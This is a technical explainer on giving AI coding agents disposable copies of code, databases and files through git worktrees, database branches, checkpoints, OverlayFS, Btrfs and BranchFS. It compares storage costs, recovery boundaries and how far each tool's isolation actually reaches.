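# Isolating AI agents from live state with worktrees, database branches and snapshots

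## What a disposable copy is and why agents are given one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read and change files, databases and online services. A disposable copy is a writable copy of some of these that a person or program can throw away without harming the original. The original is usually live state, meaning the files, data and running services that real users and colleagues depend on now. Programmers made disposable copies for themselves long before agents existed, such as a second folder for a risky change or a test database filled with last week's data. They now make them for agents too, because an agent works fast, makes mistakes, and often acts before anyone has read what it is about to do.

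### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a context (the instructions, the earlier actions and their results), looks for tool requests in the model's output, runs the tool, and adds the result to the context for the next call. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows this pattern, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). Anthropic's, Claude Code, does too, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides its loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

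For example, the owner of a small web shop might ask an agent why refunded orders still count towards the monthly total. The model first outputs a request to search the code for the word "refund". The harness runs the search and appends the matching lines to the model's context. Separate requests then open a file, edit it, and run the tests. Twenty such rounds may pass before the owner sees an answer.

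In a chat, a wrong sentence does no damage until somebody relies on it, and the harness can always remove it from the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formalizes how this differs from changes to the outside world by splitting an agent's state at time *t* into two parts. *E*ₜ is the agent's context, which can always be restored by cutting it back. *W*ₜ is the changes the agent has made to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. Suppose the agent in the shop runs `DELETE FROM orders` without the condition that would have limited it to test orders. By the time the owner reads the command, the orders are gone, and the invoicing program may already have run on an empty table. Agents have deleted production databases in much this way.

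Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a tax example in *Agentic Data Environments*. An agent that reads financial records to estimate last quarter's revenue may produce a wrong figure, which someone then corrects. If the agent also reconciles the accounts and files the return, it has overwritten records and submitted a legal document, so the same mistake can lead to a penalty.

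### Fork, work, evaluate, then commit or discard

The techniques for giving agents copies differ a good deal in their machinery, but they share one cycle:

1. Fork. A system makes a copy of some state as it stands at one moment, the fork point.
2. Work. The agent changes the copy, and the original stays as it was.
3. Evaluate. Tests, a person or another program examine the result.
4. Commit or discard. Someone brings the changes back to the original, or deletes the copy.

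*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an operating-system mechanism built around these steps. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for databases, uses nearly the same loop, and one of its examples fits the shop. The example uses database branches, which are named, writable copies of a database. Each branch starts from a chosen state of its parent and then changes independently.

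An agent has to sort customers into loyalty tiers. It forks branch B1 from the main database and adds an empty `tier` column there. Then it forks B2 from B1 and fills the column from each customer's payment history. Test queries on B2 show almost everybody in the lowest tier, so the thresholds were badly chosen. The agent doesn't have to work out which commands would reverse this attempt, because the column is still empty in B1. It forks B3 from B1 and fills the column using new thresholds. The tests pass, so the agent merges B3 into the main database and deletes B1 and B2.

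In a second arrangement, the agent works on the original, and saved snapshots provide a way to undo changes. A snapshot is the saved content of some state at one instant; a checkpoint is a snapshot from the middle of an agent's session, to which the session can return. Rollback restores an earlier snapshot and discards everything written since. If the state is shared, meaning that more than one person, program or agent can change it, rollback can also discard other writers' work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this on small text files in *Can You Undo It?*. Restoring the whole file brought back the starting bytes exactly, but in both scenarios where a second writer had edited the file after the agent, it also erased that writer's work. If the agent had worked on a fork, discarding its changes would not have affected the second writer's work.

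Committing a fork is difficult if the original has changed since the fork was made. Wang and Zheng avoid this by making the original read-only while copies of it exist, and by letting only the first successful copy commit. That suits a folder of files on one machine, but not a shop's database, which has to keep recording orders while an agent works.

### Copy-on-write and what a copy costs

Duplicating all the data in a large database for every fork would be too expensive for most teams. Most of the systems that agents use therefore rely on copy-on-write, in which the original and the copy share their stored data until one of them changes a piece, and the system then duplicates only that piece. Databricks' *Branches*, the documentation for its hosted database service Lakebase, illustrates this with three blocks of data, A, B and C. A new branch consists of three pointers to the parent's blocks.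 When someone changes B on the branch, the system writes a new block, B′, for the branch. The parent keeps the old B, and the two still share A and C.

The arithmetic is simple. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, keeps every table and index in pages of a fixed size, usually 8 kB, as PostgreSQL's *Database Page Layout* explains. Suppose the shop's database holds 100 GB, which is about 12 million pages, and an agent's work on a branch changes 20,000 of them. The branch then needs

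20,000 × 8,192 bytes = 163,840,000 bytes, or about 164 MB.

Fifty branches with that many changes each need about 8 GB on top of the original. Fifty full copies would need 5 TB.

The storage a copy needs depends on how many pieces the agent changes, not on the size of the database. A piece can be much larger than the change inside it. If the agent alters 20,000 rows of 100 bytes and each sits on a different page, 2 MB of new data takes up 164 MB of storage. BranchFS, the file system that Wang and Zheng built, uses even larger pieces and copies a whole file the first time the agent changes it. This hardly matters for source code, but it would matter a great deal for a database that keeps its tables in files of a gigabyte each.

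An ordinary task can touch nearly all the data in a table. Filling a new column for every customer, as in the loyalty example, can rewrite every page of the customer table. Ang and colleagues ran a workload of this kind, with schema changes followed by updates to existing rows. The branches took up 4.0 GB of extra storage on Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, and 93.1 MB on Dolt, a database whose storage structure is modelled on version control. Neon had completed only 25 of the 100 steps. The researchers warn that Neon's storage figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the service reports them late and can miss space it has already reclaimed. Even so, a gap of more than forty times suggests that the page arithmetic describes a best case, for light edits, and is a poor guide to migrations.

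The storage bill also depends on whether anyone deletes the copy. Neon's *Which managed Postgres services support giving each engineer a full copy* gives the example of a 50 GB database with ten branches that write 200 MB each, for a total of 52 GB of billed storage. Neon caps the charge for a branch at the full size of its data, so a branch that diverges far enough from its parent costs as much as a full copy. For a branch of a 100 GB database with 1 GB of changes, Databricks charges for about 1 GB if the branch has an expiry date and for the full data size if it has none. These charges don't include computing power. Copy-on-write shares only stored data, so fifty branches that run tests at the same time still need processors and memory for fifty test runs.

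### The recovery boundary

Every copy leaves something out. The recovery boundary is the line between the state that a snapshot captures and everything beyond it, and the word "undo" means little until someone has said where that line runs. For the shop, it depends on the kind of copy:

| Layer of the shop | Kind of copy that captures it |
|---|---|
| Code | A git worktree, or any snapshot of the disk |
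| Installed packages | A snapshot of the file system, a container or a whole machine |
| Running processes | A snapshot that includes memory |
| Database | A database branch, or a machine snapshot if the database runs on that machine |
| File storage (product photos, invoices) | A branch of the storage service, where the provider offers one |
| Payment provider | None |
| Customers' inboxes | None |

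Most software projects use git to record the history of their code. A git worktree is an extra working directory attached to an existing repository, with its own checked-out branch. It gives the agent separate source files but does not protect the application's database. A database branch isolates the data but not the source files. Some providers include more in a branch. On Neon, for example, it also includes file storage if the parent branch has that enabled. A preview environment is a temporary deployment of the whole application for one proposed change, with freshly built code connected to whichever database its owner chooses.

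The last two rows cover things that belong to other organisations and other people, which snapshots can't restore. Guo and colleagues compared four systems that checkpoint an agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment where its commands run. All four restore local files and processes, but none restores the state of a remote service. The shop can refund a wrong charge, which is a form of compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it.

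Restoring or branching only one of several layers that depend on each other can cause faults. If the shop restores its database to the moment before the loyalty column existed but leaves the web server running, the server may still have the old list of columns in memory and query a column that no longer exists. Ang, Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in a Python session connected to a database. Branching only the database leaves Python with stale information, while branching only Python lets trial updates leak into data that other branches read. They propose copying everything a live session depends on and sharing the rest, but it is hard to compute what the session depends on.

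The agent's own context is another, easily overlooked layer. After a rollback, the conversation still describes changes that no longer exist. Planarian, Guo and colleagues' system, leaves the conversation in place and appends a note about what it has restored, so the agent still has a record of the failed attempt.

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for a restore to put things back exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever performs the restore must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. If an agent sets every price in a shop to one pound and the owner restores the right prices ten minutes later from a perfect snapshot, the restore meets the first two conditions but not the third, because customers have seen the prices and some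 have bought. *L3M* (2026), a harness with an undo function, uses its tool categories to separate effects it can restore fully from those where it can restore only the agent's own state.

This is the best argument for forking before the work starts. If the agent had changed the prices on a branch, no customer would have seen them, and the third condition would have held without relying on luck. But it holds only while programs inside the copy cannot reach systems outside it. A copied web server that has the shop's real payment key will charge real cards. Such a charge is an external effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the recovery boundary, and deleting the copy does not reverse it.

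### Three reasons to make copies

The simplest use of a disposable copy is to contain an agent's mistakes. Each agent gets its own copy, and the main requirement is that the copy cover everything the agent's tools can reach. The slowdown can be small. Guo and colleagues measured a 1% to 3% increase in completion time on system and database administration tasks.

Copies also keep agents working in parallel from interfering with each other. If two agents share one folder and one of them renames a function while the other is running tests that call it, the second agent goes looking for a fault it did not cause. Their processes can conflict too, and Wang and Zheng mention one agent's test runner killing another's. When copies are used for parallel work, the team wants to keep most of them, because each holds a different finished piece of work, and then has to combine them.

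The third use is to try several solutions to one task and keep the best. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as language models made more attempts at turning questions into database queries. Those queries only read data, so the result supports making more attempts but is little evidence for copies, which become necessary once the attempts write data. For that case, Ang, Durand and colleagues cite an experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which a search that forked and revisited intermediate states raised the success rate from 3.4% to 30.6%.

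Exploration on this scale makes far more copies than the other two uses, and nearly all of them hold failed attempts. A single tree search can produce thousands of branches, some lasting only milliseconds. Liu and colleagues report that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Exploration also depends more on the evaluation step. An agent that makes fifty attempts against a weak set of tests has fifty chances to pass them with a wrong solution, and if one passes, the cycle will commit it to the original.

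## Git worktrees: separate files, shared machine

A git worktree gives an agent its own folder of source files without a second copy of the project's history. Programmers used worktrees before agents did, for example to make an urgent fix while the main folder held a half-finished change. Worktrees are now a standard way to run several coding agents at once. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends three to five parallel sessions, each in its own worktree.

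### What `git worktree add` creates

Suppose the shop's repository is in `/work/shop` and the owner wants an agent to fix the refund bug. The owner runs `git worktree add ../refunds` in that folder. According to Git's manual, the command creates:

- a branch called `refunds`, which starts at the owner's current commit;
- a directory, `/work/refunds`, with a copy of every tracked file in that commit (tracked files are the ones whose history git records);
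- a small text file named `.git` in that directory, with the line `gitdir: /work/shop/.git/worktrees/refunds`;
- the private directory at that path, which holds the worktree's own HEAD and index.

HEAD records which branch or commit the worktree is on. The index holds the changes that will go into the next commit. Each worktree has its own HEAD and index, so the agent can switch branches or prepare a commit without altering anything the owner sees in `/work/shop`.

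When the agent runs a git command in `/work/refunds`, git uses the `.git` file to find two directories. It reads HEAD and the index from the private directory and nearly everything else from the main repository's `.git` directory. According to Git's description of the repository layout, the shared items include the object store (all commits and file contents), branches, tags, configuration and hooks (scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit).

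Worktrees also share the stash, where `git stash` puts unfinished changes. Neither manual page states this, but it follows because git stores the stash as `refs/stash`, and worktrees share everything under `refs/` except `refs/bisect`, `refs/worktree` and `refs/rewritten`.

| Part of the project or machine | Between two worktrees |
|---|---|
| Tracked source files | Separate |
| Ignored files (`.env`, installed packages, build output) | Separate, and missing at first |
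| HEAD and index | Separate |
| Commits and stored file contents | Shared |
| Branches, tags and stash | Shared |
| Git configuration | Shared, unless someone turns on per-worktree settings |
| Hooks | Shared |
| Network ports | Shared |
| Database server on the laptop | Shared |
| Containers and their storage volumes | Shared if they have fixed names |
| Package caches and the user's home folder | Shared |
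| Permission to write elsewhere on the disk | Shared |

### What the sharing saves

A clone from a server stores the whole history again. If the shop's history takes up 1.5 GB and its checked-out files 200 MB, four extra clones need 4 × 1.7 = 6.8 GB, while four extra worktrees need 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 GB. Worktrees are also quicker to create and delete. *AblateCell* (2026), which describes an agent that disables parts of research code to see which ones matter, gives this speed as a reason for using a worktree for each experiment.

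The saving applies only to the history. Git writes out every tracked file in full, whether or not the agent will change it, so a worktree is not copy-on-write. Installed packages take up more space. In JavaScript projects, the `node_modules` folder that holds them can take up hundreds of megabytes per worktree, according to pnpm, a package manager.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that four agents in parallel worktrees finished 3.2 to 3.9 times faster than one agent doing the same tasks in sequence. The researchers estimated the one-agent time by adding up the four agents' running times. If the agents slowed each other down by competing for the same processors, that sum is too high and overstates the speedup.

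*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compares a single agent with a team in which a manager agent divides a programming task among other agents, each in its own worktree, and merges their commits into the main branch as they finish. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team scored 59.1% and the single agent 53.1% on Commit0-Lite, where agents write Python libraries. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the team scored 63.3% and the single agent 57.2%. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the worktrees, because the team also had a manager and a plan showing which parts of the task depended on others.

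But on Commit0-Lite, with the same model, the team took more than twice as long as the single agent and cost about four times as much. The parts of these tasks depend on each other, so agents sometimes have to wait for another agent's code and merge it before continuing. Worktrees save the most time when the tasks are independent.

### Git commands that reach other worktrees

Most everyday commands affect only the worktree where the agent runs them. `git add` changes that worktree's index, and `git reset --hard` changes its files and branch. Commits go into the shared object store, so the owner can inspect or merge the agent's branch from `/work/shop` without copying anything between repositories.

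The stash is riskier because worktrees share it. If one agent stashes its changes at 10:00 and another does so at 10:01, the first agent's `git stash pop` at 10:02 takes the newest entry, which is the other agent's work. `git config` normally changes the settings of every worktree, and `git branch -D` can delete a finished branch that another agent was about to merge. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that gives each task its own worktree but still needs a lock on the repository, so that only one task at a time can check out, stash, merge and pop.

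Worktrees also share hooks and configuration, so an agent in one worktree can cause code to run in another. If an agent edits the hook that runs before commits, the owner's next commit in the main folder will run the edited script. The configuration can also contain filter drivers, which are commands git runs when it writes files to disk. Claude Code skips the repository's own filter drivers when it creates a worktree because, as Anthropic explains, anything that can write to the repository, including the agent, could have added one. As a result, if a project keeps large files outside git with the Git LFS extension, its new worktrees may contain small placeholder files until someone downloads the real ones.

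Git normally refuses to check out the same branch in two worktrees. A branch is a single pointer to the latest commit, and OpenAI's *Worktrees*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that moving that pointer from two worktrees could lose commits. Codex avoids the problem by starting each worktree on a commit with no branch attached, a state called detached HEAD. The owner can create a branch later if the work is worth keeping.

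### How agent tools create, fill and remove worktrees

Agent tools differ in where they start a new worktree. By default, Claude Code starts from the default branch on the remote server, so the worktree lacks any commits the owner has not pushed. Codex starts from a branch the user picks and copies in any uncommitted changes on that branch. Nous Research's Hermes agent fetches the latest remote commit and creates a new branch from it, according to the company's *Git Worktrees*. An owner who asks an agent to continue a half-finished change needs to know the tool's starting point, or the agent may work from code that lacks the change.

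A new worktree contains only tracked files. According to workmux, a tool that manages worktrees for agents, new ones "start broken (no .env, no node_modules, no dev server)". Claude Code copies in any ignored files listed in `.worktreeinclude`. Codex can run a setup script, which OpenAI suggests for installing dependencies. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes similar setup commands, and its JavaScript example installs packages and copies `.env` from the main folder. That file often holds passwords and keys, which the agent can then read.

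Because worktrees fill the disk, all four tools delete some of them automatically, and their rules differ in how much work can disappear:

- Claude Code asks before it removes a worktree with changes or new commits at the end of an interactive session. Its periodic clean-up leaves worktrees with uncommitted changes or unpushed commits alone.
- Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees it manages and saves a snapshot of the work before deleting one.
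- Hermes removes worktrees that have been idle for 24 hours, or 72 if the user named them. It first archives unfinished work as a commit, which it keeps for 30 days by default. The archive omits ignored files, so a report that an agent wrote to an ignored folder is lost.
- Cursor keeps the 25 newest on the machine. Its clean-up can also delete worktrees that someone made by hand with `git worktree add`.

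Committed work is generally safer than uncommitted files, since the commits are stored in the main repository. But if the user tells Claude Code to remove a worktree, it deletes the worktree's branch too.

### Two agents on one laptop

Suppose the owner runs two agents, one fixing refunds in `/work/refunds` and the other adding loyalty tiers in `/work/loyalty`. Each can edit its own source files without overwriting the other's. Then both start the shop's web server to test their changes.

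The server listens on port 3000. A port is a number that directs network traffic to a program, and normally only one program on a machine can listen on a given port, so the second server fails to start. Microsoft's *Running Multiple Instances of an Aspire AppHost Without Port Conflicts* (2026) gives a typical error message: "Port 17370 is already in use by another application". Aspire is Microsoft's tool for running applications made of several services.

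It is worse if the refund agent overlooks the error message and opens port 3000 anyway, because it then sees the loyalty agent's version of the shop. Its fix seems to have no effect, and it may start changing code that was already correct. An agent can easily make this mistake because the project's instructions usually give one fixed address. In *How to work with worktrees?*, a question on Cursor's user forum, Ingvar complains that agents in worktrees always try to use the same server on port 3000.

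The database causes a less visible conflict. Both worktrees have a copy of the same `.env` file, which points to a development database called `shop_dev`. The refund agent runs a migration (a script that changes a database's structure) that renames the column `refunded` to `refund_status`. The loyalty agent's tests now fail because they still query `refunded`. The cause is outside the loyalty agent's worktree, and git reports no conflict because the two agents have not edited the same file.

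One of Cursor's example worktree setups copies `.env` from the main folder and then runs the project's migrations. If that file points to a shared database, just creating a worktree can change the tables that every other agent is using.

Many projects run their database in Docker, which packages programs into containers and keeps lasting data in storage areas called volumes. Docker Compose, which starts several containers together, names containers and volumes after the project's folder by default, so two worktrees with different folder names get separate ones. If the project sets a fixed name instead, both worktrees use the same containers and volumes. If one agent then runs `docker compose down --volumes` to get a clean start, it stops the database the other agent is using and deletes its data.

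Shared package caches are mostly harmless because they hold downloaded files that nobody edits, but the risk depends on how a worktree uses them. Cursor advises against linking a worktree's packages to the main folder's, because this can cause problems in the main folder. If two worktrees share one `node_modules` folder, an agent that upgrades a package in one also upgrades it in the other. pnpm has an option that gives each worktree its own `node_modules`, filled with links to a common store, so two branches can use different versions of a package and a new worktree takes up almost no extra space. An agent that edits a package's code in place while debugging can still cause problems in other worktrees, because their links lead to the same copy.

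### Repairs and what they cost

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists three common fixes for these collisions: each worktree gets its own environment file, scratch database and range of ports.

A script can compute the port from the worktree's name, for example by turning the name into a number from 0 to 999 and adding 3,000. With 15 worktrees, the chance that at least two get the same port is

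1 − (999/1000 × 998/1000 × … × 986/1000) ≈ 10%.

Keeping a list of the ports in use or letting the operating system pick a free one is safer. In January, Microsoft (2026) published an account of scripts that gave each worktree its own ports for Aspire. By April, Aspire had an `--isolated` option that picks random free ports for every run and keeps each run's passwords and connection settings separate. The services in an Aspire application can still find each other because they look up addresses while running. Changing ports may break other parts of a project, though. For instance, many login services send users back only to addresses registered in advance.

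The setup script can create a separate database called `shop_refunds`, write that name into the worktree's `.env`, run the migrations and load some test data. This stops the two agents from changing each other's tables. But the new database contains only that test data, so a bug that depends on years of real orders may not show up. A database branch avoids this by starting with the parent database's data.

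A development container puts the worktree's whole environment in a container with its own network, so both servers can use port 3000 in separate containers. *Coasts* (2026) describes a free tool that sets up containers, ports and volumes for each worktree. By default, the worktree's `.git` file contains an absolute path to the main repository, so git commands fail if the container mounts only `/work/refunds`. The owner has to mount the main `.git` directory too, which again gives the agent access to the shared hooks and configuration.

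A worktree provides enough isolation for some tasks. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark in which agents update a project's tests after its code has changed, uses a worktree for each task because a container per project would have been heavier and no better isolated for this purpose. This works as long as no two test suites need the same port or database.

Each repair adds to the setup that every new worktree needs. If installing packages and preparing a database takes three minutes, the delay matters little for an hour's work, but it turns a five-minute fix into an eight-minute one. Someone also has to maintain the setup script as the project changes.

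### A worktree does not confine a process

Worktrees keep each agent's files in a separate directory only by convention. The agent's commands usually run under the owner's user account, with the same permission to write to `/work/shop` as to `/work/refunds`. Git does not prevent the agent from running `cp fix.js ../shop/` or `rm -rf ../loyalty`.

Some tools add their own checks. While a session is in a worktree, Claude Code blocks its editing tools from changing files in the main folder, and it refuses commands that run there or direct git there. It also refuses a command if it cannot tell from the text whether any git it runs would stay inside the worktree. These checks catch ordinary mistakes, but they don't track which files a command writes. Anthropic states, for example, that they don't block a `cp` into the main folder. If the owner permanently approves a command in one worktree, the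 approval normally applies in all of them and remains after that worktree is removed.

Sometimes the agent is not in a worktree. The assistant in *KISS Sorcar* works directly in the user's folder if the repository has no commits or is in a detached HEAD state, and Codex runs its scheduled tasks in the project folder if the project does not use git. In January 2026, a thread on Cursor's forum reported parallel agents writing to the main repository instead of their worktrees. Worktrees separate the work only of agents that stay in their own folders, so Nous Research's claim that they give "strong guarantees" that agents will not interfere with each other is too strong. To keep an agent in its folder, the owner needs restrictions that the operating system enforces, such as a separate user account, a sandbox or a container.

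## File checkpoints and branching filesystems

A worktree separates an agent's files from everyone else's, but it doesn't let the owner restore an earlier version unless the agent committed it. Most coding agents therefore save their own checkpoints. These work well for ordinary edits to source files, but many miss changes the agent makes through shell commands. A filesystem can capture those changes because every command has to write through it.

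### What a coding agent's checkpoint saves

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and backs up each file before its editing tools change it. To go back, the user types `/rewind`, picks an earlier prompt, and chooses to restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring files returns modified files to their earlier content and deletes files the agent has created since, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints of a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last one.

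Other tools save at different moments and cover different parts of the project. The table below also draws on Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, Cline's *Checkpoints*, Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, and Google's *Rewind* and *Checkpointing*, which describe separate features of the Gemini command-line agent.

| Tool | Restore points | Changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|
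| Claude Code | Every prompt | Stay after a rewind |
| Gemini, `/rewind` | Every prompt | Stay after a rewind |
| Gemini, `/restore` (off by default) | Every file-changing tool call the user approves | Reverted, if a snapshot came first |
| VS Code | Every request | Stay after a restore |
| Cline | Every file edit or command | Reverted |
| Hermes (off by default) | File edits and certain destructive commands, at most once per turn and folder | Saved in part, and often skipped on restore |

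Shell commands are hard to checkpoint because the harness can't tell in advance which files they will change. An editing tool receives the file's path as an argument, so the harness can copy that file first. But a shell command such as `npm install` or `python3 setup.py` can change thousands of files whose paths don't appear in the command.

Suppose the owner asks the refund agent to add a PDF receipt to each refund. The agent edits `refunds.js` with its editing tool and runs `npm install` to add a PDF library. The command puts the library in `node_modules` and records it in `package.json` and `package-lock.json`. The owner dislikes the receipts and rewinds. In Claude Code, `refunds.js` returns to its old content, but the library and its entries in the two package files remain. Anthropic states that a rewind cannot undo changes made by Bash commands, and Google gives the same limit for `/rewind`.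 Microsoft warns that restoring a checkpoint does not reverse completed terminal commands.

An unused library does little harm, but a half-restored change can do more. An agent might rename the function `total` to `netTotal`, changing the definition with its editing tool and the forty calls with one `sed -i` command, which replaces text in many files at once. If the user then rewinds, the definition goes back to `total` but the forty calls still use `netTotal`. The shop now crashes, and its code is in a state it was never in during the session.

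Claude Code's checkpoints also have smaller gaps. A rewind usually doesn't undo edits by a subagent, which is a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task. It usually doesn't undo changes to files that are symbolic or hard links either, including the packages that pnpm links into a project.

Damage outside the project folder is even harder to undo. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project, such as system settings, personal documents and keys. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable and 31% were easy to reverse, for instance with `git checkout`. People are more likely to publish a disaster than a near miss, so these shares are a poor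 guide to how often agents destroy files. They do suggest that even a perfect checkpoint of the project folder would leave a lot of damage that it could not undo.

If the user restores the files but not the conversation, the agent's context is out of date. Planarian automatically adds a note about the restore, whereas Google tells Gemini users they may have to inform the model themselves. Cline recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was useful but the code was bad. Gemini's `/restore` restores both the files and the conversation, and offers the original tool call again so the user can run, change or ignore it.

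### Shadow repositories

Cline catches changes made by shell commands by saving the whole project after every tool use. It commits the files to a shadow repository, a second git repository with its own history, and leaves the project's own repository alone. The next commit picks up new content whether an editing tool, `npm` or `sed` changed the file.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with both kinds of checkpoint. OpenDev logs the edits made by its own tools, and the user can reverse the latest one with a single command. The log doesn't record side effects, such as `npm install` changing `package-lock.json`, so OpenDev also keeps a shadow repository and runs `git add .` at every step that modifies files.

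That command normally skips ignored files. After an undo in the receipt example, `package-lock.json` would return to its old content but `node_modules` would still hold the PDF library, so the owner would have to reinstall the packages to make the two match. According to Cline, its checkpoints include files git does not track. Hermes leaves out `node_modules` and any file over 10 MB, and it does not checkpoint a folder with more than 50,000 files, not counting excluded files.

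Saving everything this often takes time and disk space. Git has to scan the folder for changes, compute a hash of each changed file and store a copy. Cline suggests turning checkpoints off if they slow down work on a very large repository. Nous Research made them optional because the storage adds up and most users never roll back. Tabnine, whose command-line agent also uses a shadow repository, warns that checkpointing fails silently on a machine without git.

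The project's own `.git` directory needs separate treatment. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a checkpoint system that neither snapshots nor copies a `.git` directory at the top of the agent's workspace. A rewind restores the files, but any commits, rebases or resets the agent made remain in the history. This gap affected only 2 of the 82 tasks in the paper's evaluation, because nearly all the others had no repository. The shop's folder, like most software projects, is itself a repository, so the gap would apply there every time.

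Restoring the whole project can also erase the owner's own edits, as Waghmare and Sufi found with single files. GitHub warned that a rewind in an earlier design of its Copilot command-line agent reverted everything since the snapshot, including manual edits and the results of shell commands, and deleted every new file. GitHub now describes a rewind that restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. The old warning about the entire workspace still appears on the same page, so it would be safer to try the feature on an unimportant folder first.

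Hermes records a hash of every file its editing tools write. By default, a rollback skips any file whose content doesn't match the recorded hash, which protects the owner's edits. But a file changed only by a shell command doesn't match either. Hermes takes a checkpoint before `sed -i`, but once it has recorded a hash for any file in the project, the default rollback doesn't restore the files `sed` changed. The `--all` option restores them but also undoes the owner's manual edits.

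### Overlay layers, Btrfs and ZFS

Every program, from `npm` to the agent's editing tool, reads and writes files through the operating system's filesystem. A filesystem can therefore record changes as they happen, and nobody has to predict them from the text of a command.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, places a writable upper layer over a read-only lower one and presents them to the agent as a single folder. When the agent first changes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer and applies the change there. When the agent deletes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS hides it with a marker in the upper layer called a whiteout. The owner can discard the agent's work by deleting the upper layer.

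This works well for one attempt that the owner will keep or throw away as a whole. Checkpoints after every command are harder because a single upper layer holds only the combined result of all changes. To preserve each step, the system has to freeze the current layer and put a new one on top. But *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that Linux fixes the stack of layers when it mounts the filesystem. Changing the stack means unmounting the filesystem, which is impossible while the agent has files open there.

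Deep stacks also slow down reading, since a file may be many layers down. *TClone* (2026), which describes a system for forking a desktop that an agent is using, measured this on a 1 MB file. The first read of data from a lower layer took about 1.3 ms without extra layers and 5.7 ms with 50. An agent that adds a layer after every command could reach 50 within one session. Renaming a file in a lower layer also makes OverlayFS copy the whole file into the upper layer, so renaming a 2 GB video writes 2 GB.

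Btrfs and ZFS are copy-on-write filesystems, so a snapshot only has to keep pointers to the existing blocks. Dong and colleagues say a snapshot takes 10 to 100 ms with Btrfs or LVM, a Linux tool that manages disk volumes, while an ordinary copy of the directory takes 100 ms to 10 seconds.

Btrfs and ZFS capture every write within the area a snapshot covers, but someone has to choose that area in advance. Zhong and colleagues note that if the owner and the agent both work in it, a rollback reverts both sets of changes. The agent can instead work on a writable copy of the snapshot. Wang and Zheng object that neither filesystem has a built-in way to commit such a copy to its parent, so the owner needs another tool to find the changed files and bring them back. The files must also already be on a Btrfs or ZFS disk, and many machines use neither.

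### How BranchFS works

Wang and Zheng designed their filesystem, BranchFS, to add the missing commit step and to run on top of whatever filesystem the machine already uses. It relies on FUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem, so it needs no administrator rights. Each branch keeps its changed files in a directory called its delta layer, and creating a branch means creating an empty one.

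Suppose the refund agent works on branch A. Before the agent edits `refunds.js`, BranchFS copies the whole file from the base folder into A's delta layer. When the agent deletes `old-report.js`, BranchFS leaves the original in place and adds a tombstone, a small file that marks the deletion, to A's delta layer. The agent then creates branch A1 from A and edits `tax.js` there.

When a program on A1 opens a file, BranchFS looks in A1's delta layer, then in A's, and finally in the base folder, stopping at the first match:

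| File requested on A1 | In A1 | In A | In the base folder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tax.js` | Edited copy | – | Original | A1's copy |
| `refunds.js` | – | Edited copy | Original | A's copy |
| `old-report.js` | – | Tombstone | Original | File does not exist |
| `cart.js` | – | – | Original | The original |

Without the tombstone, the search for `old-report.js` would continue to the base folder and the deleted file would reappear.

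A commit moves the changes up one level. When A1 commits, BranchFS collects its changed files and tombstones, applies the deletions to A, then copies the changed files into A's delta layer. It also increases a counter on A, called the epoch, which invalidates every other branch created from A. The owner sees the changes in the base folder only after A commits to it. Wang and Zheng describe a commit as atomic, meaning that other programs see either all of its changes or none. They report no test of a power loss during a commit.

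Sibling branches become invalid because they started from files that the winning branch has replaced. If a program has mapped a file from a losing branch into memory, the operating system sends it an error signal, which normally ends the program. If a branch is aborted instead, BranchFS deletes that branch's delta layer and its siblings continue.

This first-commit-wins rule suits several attempts at the same task, but not the two agents working on refunds and loyalty tiers, because whichever commits first would invalidate the other's finished work. BranchFS can't combine results from several branches. Even among attempts at the same task, the first to pass the tests may not be the best, so the accompanying Python library has a mode that waits for all attempts and commits only the one with the highest score.

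### The measurements and their limits

Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary. They ran it under Linux 6.17 on a machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, 8 GB of memory and a 240 GB solid-state drive. They report the median of ten trials.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Create a branch of 100 files | 0.292 ms |
| Create a branch of 1,000 files | 0.317 ms |
| Create a branch of 10,000 files | 0.310 ms |
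| Commit 1 KB of changes | 0.317 ms |
| Commit 100 KB | 0.514 ms |
| Commit 1 MB | 2.1 ms |
| Abort with 1 MB of changes | 0.89 ms |

Creation takes about 0.3 ms whatever the size of the folder, because it only makes an empty directory. This excludes the command-line program's startup time. Commit time grows with the amount of changed data. At the rate for 1 MB, committing 200 MB of new packages would take about 0.4 seconds, and probably more if they consist of many small files.

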